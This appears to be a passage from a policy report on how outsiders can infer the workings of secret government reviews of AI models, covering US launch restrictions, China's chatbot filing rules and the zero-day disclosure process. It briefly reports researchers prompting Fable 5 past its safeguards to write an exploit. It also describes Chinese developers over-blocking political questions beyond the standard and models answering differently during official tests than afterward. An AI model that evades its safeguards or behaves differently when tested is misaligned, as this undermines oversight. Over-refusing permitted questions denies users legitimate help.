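| By late September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Selected US organisations | Anthropic was coordinating wider access with the government |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Cyber defenders | Feedback and work on guardrails |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | None |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations | Weaker safeguards than Fable 5.2 |
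| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Paying users | None |

The date for Mythos Preview comes from the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, and the date for Opus 4.8 comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The dates for the two 5.2 models come from Anthropic's November announcement.

Developers limited four of the six launches before August and three or four of the six afterwards, depending on how one counts Astra. These figures show no clear change, but a large effect could easily go undetected in so few launches. If the reviews doubled the share of limited launches from 30% to 60%, an outsider would need about 42 launches from each period to detect the change by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). If the reviews raised the share from 20% to 80%, about a dozen from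 each period would be enough.

Delays are even harder to measure. If ordinary launch delays have a standard deviation of 30 days, an outsider would need about 16 launches in each group being compared to detect an average added delay of 30 days, and about 63 to detect one of 15. The outsider would also have to know when each company had meant to launch, which companies seldom announce. Pichai's promise of Gemini 3.5 Pro in June was an exception.

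At the pace of these six launches since August, it would take more than two years to reach 42. Finding 42 earlier launches would mean going back to about 2024, when no model was nearly as good at hacking. The launches also aren't independent, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as are the two 5.2 models. The choice of launches matters too, since adding Google's Flash models would make limits look rarer.

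Government involvement also began before August. Officials were approving partners by 25 June, so GPT-5.6 belongs with the later launches despite its earlier date. A better comparison would be between models the framework covers and similar ones it exempts, such as open-weight models, over the same months. If only the covered models were released more slowly, competition and computing shortages would be less likely explanations, because they affect both groups.

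### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the Anthropic case, outsiders know the cause because the order became public. Anthropic received it on 12 June, three days after the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, from using the two models without a government licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

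Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown identified in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter.

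Before the letter's text was public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* correctly named the 2018 Act as the likely basis, reasoning from press reports that Lutnick had issued the order. But it described the version of the power that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and the letter used the one for military intelligence. An outsider who learns which official acted can often work out the statute but may still miss the clause. House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June also relied on public accounts and experts for their understanding of the legal basis, according to their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

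The legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

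The restrictions ended in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations. An outsider would have been wrong to treat 30 June as the end of official influence over Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working with the government on giving others access.

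### What each side said

According to Anthropic, the order came after Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5, despite its safeguards, into identifying several software flaws and writing code to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models found the same flaws when it investigated, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. On 12 June it called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

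Officials said much less. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation at a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were made elsewhere in the department and named CAISI.

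Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be accurate. CAISI might have judged the safeguards strong while Lutnick judged that any gap in them was too risky in a model this capable. Or CAISI might have fully tested the original safeguards only after the order. But Anthropic is reporting the opinion of an agency that had power over its business, and Kessler was defending his own bureau, so CAISI's actual findings would be better evidence than either statement.

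According to Anthropic, US and British government testers spent weeks probing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The launch went ahead, and the order followed a private company's report. A restriction that comes soon after government testing may therefore have nothing to do with what the testers found.

It is also unclear whether officials applied a general rule. Defense One (2026) noted that the order did not mention GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's comparable security model. Just Security reported speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that theory somewhat, because officials also held back a rival. But they made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas they issued Anthropic a legal order after it had launched.

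### A change that users could measure

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but that the new safeguards also block more harmless coding requests than the old ones did. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

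Even if Anthropic had kept this quiet, outsiders could have detected it by sending the same harmless coding requests to the model before and after the suspension. About 1,100 requests each time would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 8% in the share blocked. Model launches are far less numerous, so changes to release dates are much harder to establish than changes to safeguards. A test like this can show that a company changed something and roughly when, but not who asked for the change.

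Outsiders could also mistake an ordinary business decision for a government condition. When Fable 5 returned, most subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. They could use the model beyond that week by buying credits, which suggests that the cap was meant to manage demand or price rather than to address a security concern. Someone who noticed only the cap might have thought the Commerce Department had demanded it.

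### Did the suspension belong to the framework?

The suspension did not result from a review under the voluntary framework, which officials finished only seven weeks later. Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law, not the executive order, and Kessler said the department had issued the letter without a review by other agencies. The Congressional Research Service lists the suspension among the administration's "other approaches", separately from the order.

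In practice, though, the two are connected. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. He had been asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, so his answer was close to a threat. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, which it presented partly as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. The suspension may have secured some of these promises, but Anthropic had a record of cooperating and might have made them anyway.

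An outsider counting the results of framework reviews should therefore leave out the suspension. It is better evidence of why a developer might agree to a "voluntary" review.

### Who tests first, Washington or London?

On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request is one of the better-supported leaks about the US system, because the confirmation came from a government that had its own knowledge of the request and no obvious reason to invent a restriction on its own testers.

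A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Taken literally, the second remark means that the US government tests every new frontier model, which would resolve much of the uncertainty about which models the framework covers, though the official was defending an awkward request to an ally and had reason to make it sound routine. British testers had also worked on Fable 5 before its June launch, so if the policy already existed, it allowed them to test that model at some point before release.

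Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, at least for a time. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations and said it was coordinating wider access with the US government. The British testers may have been among the foreign partners still waiting, which outsiders could not have distinguished from compliance.

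There is less evidence about OpenAI. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, but ran short of time. This could be because British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish, or because OpenAI was in a hurry. The release came three weeks before Politico's story, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI responded to the request.

The request may not have lasted long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that companies could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters got no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the original request.

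Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In a December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AISI described tests of a version from before that release, so British early access had not ended. By then the administration had reportedly dropped its September request, so the tests don't show that Anthropic defied the White House. They don't confirm that the request was dropped either, because it allowed UK AISI to test a model after US agencies had done so, which could also have happened before release. US agencies would have received Mythos 5.2 first if the request was still in force, whereas either government could have received it first if the request had been dropped. Neither government has published the date it received the model, so the order is not publicly known.

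## What have researchers learned about China's model reviews?

China reviews public chatbots before release. Its regulator publishes very little about how it judged any particular model, but anyone can read the standards, so researchers can check interviews and the models' answers against them. Outsiders can't do this with the US framework, which is unpublished.

### From self-assessment to public listing

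China's government issued rules for generative AI services in summer 2023. Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, including ordinary chatbots. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the developer of such a service must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before release.

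The legal text left it unclear whether the review would be more than paperwork, because the filing procedure came from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies register up to 10 working days after launch. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process. The lawyers said that public-facing generative models go through both the older registration, which is largely a formality, and a much harder filing in which officials test the model.

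The developer first tests its own model or hires an outside assessor. Under the 2024 technical rules, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and its legal compliance all had to sign an in-house report. The developer submits the report with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and other documents, and creates accounts for the provincial regulator to test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and the officials test it again. The provincial office forwards the application to the national CAC, and the model appears in a public register only after final approval, according to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. An app that only calls a model already on file can use a lighter provincial registration, as the consultancy AppInChina explains in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*.

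Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought officials were in effect licensing models, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, since officials get the model before launch and can keep it offline. But the lawyers contradicted each other on whether the company or the CAC starts the harder filing, and on whether provincial officials run tests or just pass on documents. Bit Wise suggests that practice may differ by province.

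### The numbers in the technical standard

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published detailed rules in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft it, and its full text is public as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

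Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of trade secrets and privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer writes three banks of test questions: a general one covering all 31 risks, one of questions the model should refuse, and one of questions it should answer. The last includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

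| Rule | 2024 document | National standard in force in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General bank of at least 2,000 questions | Recommended | In an appendix "for reference" |
| At least 90% safe answers, on a sample of 1,000 or more | Required | Required; the sample size is in the appendix |
| At least 95% refusals, on 300 or more forbidden questions | Required | In the appendix |
| At most 5% refusals, on 300 or more permitted questions | Required | In the appendix |
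| List of at least 10,000 blocked keywords | Recommended | In the appendix |
| Suspending users who enter banned content | After three times in a row or five in a day | After a number of times that the company sets and announces |

The numbers for testing models stayed the same in 2025, but their legal force changed. The main text still requires 90% safe answers and tells developers to refuse extreme questions and answer all others. The 95% and 5% rates moved to the appendix, and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued the whole document as a recommended standard. Georgetown University researchers who published a translation in May 2026 doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. But the standard says it supports the filing process, so a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to meet the appendix's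 numbers.

Passing the standard depends partly on luck. A developer that draws 300 forbidden questions needs its model to refuse at least 285. A model that would refuse 97% of the whole bank passes about 98% of the time, one that would refuse 95% passes a little over half the time, and one that would refuse 93% passes about one time in ten. A borderline model could fail one round and pass the next without any change to the model.

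Missing a threshold didn't automatically stop an application under the 2024 rules. A developer could report that it met the requirements only partially, explain why, and describe its plan to fix the problem. The document does not say what the regulator would do with such a report.

### What company staff added

In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in the official testing, according to extracts in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team had come to the office and run the audit from a conference room. "We didn’t pass the first time; the reason wasn’t very clear," the employee said. Staff asked people at other companies what might have gone wrong, made some guesses and adjusted the model. It passed the second time, after a process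 that took months.

The Wall Street Journal had published its own account a day earlier, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes. The Journal's sources said companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline to answer. The first range is 10 to 35 times the written minimum for the general bank, and the second is 10 to 20 times the minimum of 500 for the refusal bank.

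A close reader of the standard could have predicted the subjects of the questions and the pass rates, but not that officials would visit the office, fail a model without a clear reason, or expect so many more questions than the minimum. The reader also couldn't have learned from the standard that there may be no final rejection. One of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a developer that doesn't pass changes the model and tries again, so a company can be stuck for a long time without being turned down.

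These accounts support each other well on the main point, that officials test models in repeated rounds. Bit Wise finished interviewing the lawyers in June 2024, before either newspaper story appeared, so the lawyers can't have taken this claim from those stories. The Hangzhou employee was describing first-hand experience. The reports of larger question banks have weaker support because they come only from the Journal's unnamed sources. Companies may also have written far more questions than officials demanded, to be safe.

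The press was less reliable on exact rules. The Financial Times wrote that models should reject no more than 5% of the questions put to them, but the limit applies only to the bank of permitted questions. Eighteen months later, TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarised a Journal report as describing a 2,000-question exam. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which assessors draw at least 1,000. Readers can correct these mistakes because the standard is public.

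The later report also described a new trade in which specialised agencies coach companies for the test. This suggests that by the end of 2025 the review had become predictable enough for outsiders to teach, though companies might also pay for coaching because officials explain so little. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) confirmed that chatbots still had to pass an ideological test before public release.

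### Putting the same questions to Chinese and foreign models

Researchers can also study a review by examining the models that passed it. In an output audit, they ask models from different countries the same questions and compare what the models refuse to answer, omit or get wrong.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three versions of GPT and two of Llama 2). The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in both Chinese and English for every model except Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese. They ran the tests in 2023 and 2025.

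When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key fact. DeepSeek gave these about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models they could score. Counting only refusals would also miss false answers, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

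One weakness of comparing countries this way is that the result depends on which models represent each country. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four Chinese models with four American ones on political and non-political harmful requests. The gap between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests, but randomly assigning the country labels would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. That difference disappeared when the researchers left out the two most permissive American models.

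They avoid the problem in their main experiment by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in an invented place |
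|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

In one case, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models' refusals also depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on the opinion it expressed. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

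When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave evasive answers 23% of the time, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between China and foreign settings shrank by about 42 points. Counting evasions as refusals widened the gap again, but it was still smaller than in English.

### Can a refusal reveal the rule behind it?

These audits are convincing evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently, but much weaker evidence of what the regulator demands, because other causes can produce the same refusals.

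Training data can affect how a model describes China's government. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in Nature, found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported the effect in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which did not need Chinese officials' approval to serve American users. A model can also appear to refuse a question because it lacks information. According to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), some apparent refusals were cases where the model said it did not know the politician in question.

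Company caution is another possible reason for refusals. Meta's Oversight Board found that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles but not China's leader, AP reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. Their gap of 23 points gives a rough idea of how large the difference can be without Chinese regulation. The Chinese models' gap was 62 points, which leaves 39 to explain. Part of that could still come from training data, since Chinese developers probably use more Chinese text.

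Pan and Xu tried to rule out some of these causes. Refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English questions than between Chinese and American models, whereas language should matter most if training data were the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, although Chinese models should refuse harmless questions too if they were simply worse or more timid. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model tested in a version from before the 2023 rules took effect. But it is only one model, and its origin in a university might explain its openness just as well. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* later summarised the study as finding refusal rates of 30–60% for Chinese models, which leaves out ChatGLM's 10%.

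Researchers can sometimes work out where a refusal comes from. The China Media Project watched chatbots cut off answers partway through, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the text as it appeared. Woo reported that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, so companies were adding that part after training. But Liu and colleagues found some extra sensitivity to China in the open-weight models they tested. Locating a filter doesn't show whether a company installed it because officials demanded it or because the company feared they would.

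Even if officials caused every refusal, the refusal rate would not reveal their threshold. DeepSeek's 36% would fit a rule that models refuse 95% of forbidden questions and 5% of the others, if about 34% of Pan and Xu's questions were forbidden. It would fit equally well if models had to refuse only 50% of forbidden questions and still 5% of the others, and about 69% of the questions were forbidden. An auditor who doesn't know which questions are on the regulator's list can't tell which rule applies.

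A model's outputs can suggest the opposite of the rule. A developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models have to answer questions during the official tests, but that nobody pays attention once they are public, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. Some developers then have their large models block every question about President Xi to avoid trouble. An auditor who saw this would probably infer that officials demand silence about Xi, but the written standard limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse. Developers' caution could also explain Liu and colleagues' result on criticism. Most of the Chinese models could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so they did not refuse plain criticism because they confused the two.

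The regulator's statements are better evidence that officials influence models' answers. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI and named companies that had changed their systems. It reported that 360 and DeepInsight had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content, and that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. The CAC had an interest in making its campaign look successful, but unlike any auditor, it knew what it had asked for.

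### A register that lists only successes

The CAC's register gives outsiders a dated list of approved models, which they lack in the United States. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled all 3,739 records up to April 2025 into one spreadsheet. The older registration accounted for 3,234 of them, and the newer one for generative AI services accounted for 505. Each record lists a number, approval date, product name, developer and province, and some include a short description.

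Trivium estimated from these records that officials were approving 250 to 300 tools a month, that about 2,000 companies were involved, and that state-linked organisations had registered about 22% of the tools. Counts by company are harder to interpret. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had only three, mainly because Alibaba has more subsidiaries and apps.

The register doesn't list failed applications, models that companies gave up on, or changes that officials demanded before approval. It also omits application dates, so outsiders can't calculate how long a review took. A gap between a model's foreign launch and its Chinese approval might only mean that the company filed late. A listing shows that some version satisfied officials on the approval date, but the version now in use may be different.

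A model's absence from the register is even harder to interpret. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The other 55% had not necessarily been rejected. Bit Wise notes that research institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had applied, about 56% of the others would be on the register. Nobody outside the CAC knows how many of the rest were waiting, had given up or had never applied.

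Estimates of the pace of approvals can also be wrong if they compare different categories. CEIAS, a research institute, reports totals of 611 generative AI services and 306 apps for November 2025. If Trivium's 505 were all full filings, officials added 106 in about seven months, or 15 a month. If the 505 also included lighter app registrations, the comparable total is 917, and the pace was almost 60 a month. Someone who used the wrong comparison could conclude that officials had become much stricter when they had only sorted the applications differently.

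### Which methods would work on a secret cyber test?

Of the methods used to study China's reviews, interviews are the most applicable to the US reviews, at least for learning about procedure. Hundreds of models have gone through the harder Chinese filing, so many employees and lawyers know the process, and companies share what they learn. Far fewer people have dealt with the US reviews, but they could still say how long a review lasted, how many rounds it took and whether officials explained their objections. Because the benchmark is classified, they are less likely to reveal the test itself, and businesses that coach companies to pass it are unlikely to develop.

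Auditing a model's public outputs is less useful for studying US reviews than Chinese ones. Chinese officials judge the same kind of answers that users later see, so users can roughly repeat the test. The US benchmark measures how well a model can hack, and testers may switch off the model's safeguards to measure this. A public user who gets a refusal learns about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's hacking ability. Auditors also can't examine a model that officials have kept from the public, which is the case they would most want to understand.

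Researchers could still use the design of Liu and colleagues' experiment by asking a public model to look for flaws in identical code, described once as an American company's and once as a foreign company's. A consistent difference in its responses would show that the safeguards depend on the target, but not whether the government or the developer wanted that. Running a model privately to separate the effects of its training from those of its filters would rarely help, because the US framework reportedly exempts open-weight models and outsiders can't download the closed models it covers.

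A register could help outsiders estimate the secret threshold, but only if it listed models on both sides of it. In a hypothetical case, the framework covers models that scored 60 and 75 on a public hacking test but not models that scored 30 and 45. If the public and secret tests rank models in the same order, the threshold corresponds to a public score between 45 and 60. A list of only the covered models, like China's list of successes, would show only that the threshold corresponds to a public score no higher than 60.

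## How accurate were outside inferences about other secret reviews?

Officials have released too little about the AI framework for anyone to check most inferences about it. But the US government has made two older confidential reviews partly public, so outsiders can compare earlier guesses about them with what came out later.

In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), agencies including the NSA decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret and use it for hacking. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. A zero-day is a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) decides whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security.

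### What officials said after Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers steal protected data. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. ODNI replied that no part of the federal government had known, and revealed that agencies had a formal process for deciding when to disclose flaws. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then published nine questions he would ask in such decisions, including how widely people used the software, how badly the government needed the intelligence, and how likely others were to find the flaw. In a Columbia University study, *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey (2016) calls this openness unparalleled for signals intelligence.

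The statements gave outsiders the process's name, general criteria and claimed bias toward disclosure, but not its members, deadlines, history or the number of flaws it handled. The written policy dated from February 2010, but a former White House official told Healey that it then lay "dormant" while the NSA ran its own internal review. An outsider who concluded in April 2014 that agencies had been weighing these questions together for years would have been wrong, although each official statement could have been true. Later disclosures don't settle whether Bloomberg was right about Heartbleed.

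### What the lawsuit added

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the policy under FOIA in May 2014 and sued in July. By spring 2015, ODNI had released a few heavily redacted documents, apparently none newer than 2010. EFF (2015) concluded that the process looked like "just so much vaporware", a term for a product that has been announced but not built.

That described the years from 2010 to 2013 well, though Daniel had already admitted in a November 2014 interview that agencies had not fully followed the policy. It was too harsh on the process after 2014. Participants later told Healey that senior officials met regularly, and within days of EFF's article the NSA released two emails from spring 2014 about software for running the process. EFF had inferred too much from a gap in one agency's files while another agency was still searching for records. Readers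 of ONCD's index of withheld AI records could make the same mistake.

The government first told EFF that the policy document was entirely classified. EFF reported that the government then released a redacted copy in September 2015, weeks before EFF was due to challenge the claim in court. The redactions covered every reference to using flaws offensively, but EFF noticed that two of the redacted words were visible in an older White House directive that the document quoted. In January 2016 the government released a fuller version that mentioned its "offensive and defensive mission". According to EFF, the government had sworn a few weeks earlier that even this admission could seriously damage national security.

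In March 2016, a federal judge read the document in private and upheld the remaining redactions. The redacted material included the names of some agencies and "small government components" that took part in the decisions, according to Courthouse News.

By then, readers could follow most of the stages. An agency that found a flaw notified an office in the NSA, which alerted the other agencies. Their experts tried to agree, and if they couldn't, a review board voted. *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schwartz and Knake, 2016) described this sequence but noted that the board's membership was still classified and the appeals procedure redacted. Schwartz and Knake had both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, so they may have known more than they could write.

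### Checking the guesses against the charter

In November 2017 the White House published a revised charter naming the ten departments and agencies on the board. Outsiders could have guessed nine of them. Schwartz and Knake's list of the group that designed the process pointed to ODNI, the CIA and the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security. Healey's account of which agencies had defensive interests added the Treasury and Commerce. The tenth was the Office of Management and Budget, which neither work mentioned. That office might have joined only when officials revised the process, so nine out of ten may understate the method's accuracy.

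The charter kept the stages that readers already knew and set deadlines for them. The NSA office has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five to respond, and an agency told to disclose a flaw has seven to do so. The charter also expanded Daniel's list of considerations and organised it into sections, including ones on commercial and international effects. It still gave the considerations no weights, so readers couldn't work out how much intelligence value would justify leaving a common product unpatched.

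Outsiders were less accurate about which flaws were exempt from review. The 2010 document covered flaws that foreign allies had disclosed to the United States, so a reader would have expected the board to review them. But according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, flaws are exempt if agencies receive them from a foreign government under certain agreements or buy them under a nondisclosure agreement. Healey had identified the second exemption in 2016, but only because the FBI had publicly used it after paying for a tool to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The FBI hadn't bought the details of the flaw, and its contract stopped it from finding out more.

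### Why the 91% figure misled

The best-known number about the process comes from the NSA's 2015 infographic *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise*. The agency wrote that it had historically released "more than 91 percent" of the flaws in products that had gone through its internal review and were made or used in the United States. Nothing published since has shown this to be false, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the NSA promptly told companies about nine of every ten flaws it found.

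The NSA did not say that it disclosed flaws promptly. Current and former officials said it often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them, The Japan Times (2015) reported. The NSA's 91 percent figure also excluded flaws that never entered the review and flaws in products neither made nor used in the United States. EFF pointed out the first exclusion but misquoted the NSA's "made or used" as "made and used", which would cover fewer products. The figure counted every flaw equally, although the founder of Zerodium, a company that pays researchers for zero-days, noted that some matter more than others, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015).

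Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency finds 150 flaws and 50 of them fall outside the count. It discloses 91 of the other 100, but uses 40 of those 91 for a year first. The agency can truthfully say it disclosed 91%, but it disclosed only 51 of the 150, or 34%, without using them first.

The other 9% included flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA contacted them, so the agency deliberately withheld less than 9% of that group. Omitting this made the NSA look worse than it was. Without a total, readers still couldn't tell how many flaws it had withheld.

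### Healey's estimate and the first official count

In 2016, Healey and a class of graduate students estimated that the government had dozens of zero-days, while many experts thought it had hundreds or thousands. Healey's group concluded with moderate confidence that agencies had kept dozens each year before 2014, and with high confidence that agencies had kept fewer than ten each year since.

Healey's best evidence for the later period was a leaked claim that the White House had reviewed about 100 flaws in one year, probably 2015, and kept about two. A former White House official who had worked on the process later cited those numbers in articles that the government had almost certainly reviewed. This made the leak more credible, because the official would probably have known if the numbers were badly wrong, but the articles didn't provide an independent count.

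Healey also reasoned from how many zero-days security researchers caught attackers using. Two worldwide counts for 2015 were 54 and 40. He argued that more should have turned up if the United States, China, Russia and criminal gangs were each keeping dozens or hundreds. This evidence is weaker because a spy agency that uses a flaw sparingly may never be caught.

For the years before 2014, he relied partly on a leaked NSA budget of $25.1 million for buying flaws, which implied that the government kept between 50 and 250 a year. The top of that range is well above "dozens", which helps explain why he was less confident about this period.

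The first official count became public in January 2025, when Senator Wyden's office posted ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number kept, so it can't confirm or refute Healey's estimate. The table shows how many new flaws the board would have kept at different disclosure rates, assuming it either disclosed or kept every flaw it reviewed.

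| Share of new flaws disclosed | New flaws reviewed | New flaws kept |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, as in the 2016 leak | About 30 | About 1 |
| 91% | About 32 | About 3 |
| 50% | 58 | 29 |
| 29% | 100 | 71 |

The ten reconsidered flaws provide a small check on the estimate. The board had earlier voted to keep them, so if it never kept more than nine in a year, they must have come from at least two years. That is possible, so the estimate passes, but it was unlikely to fail.

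| Inference | Main evidence at the time | What later disclosures showed |
|---|---|---|
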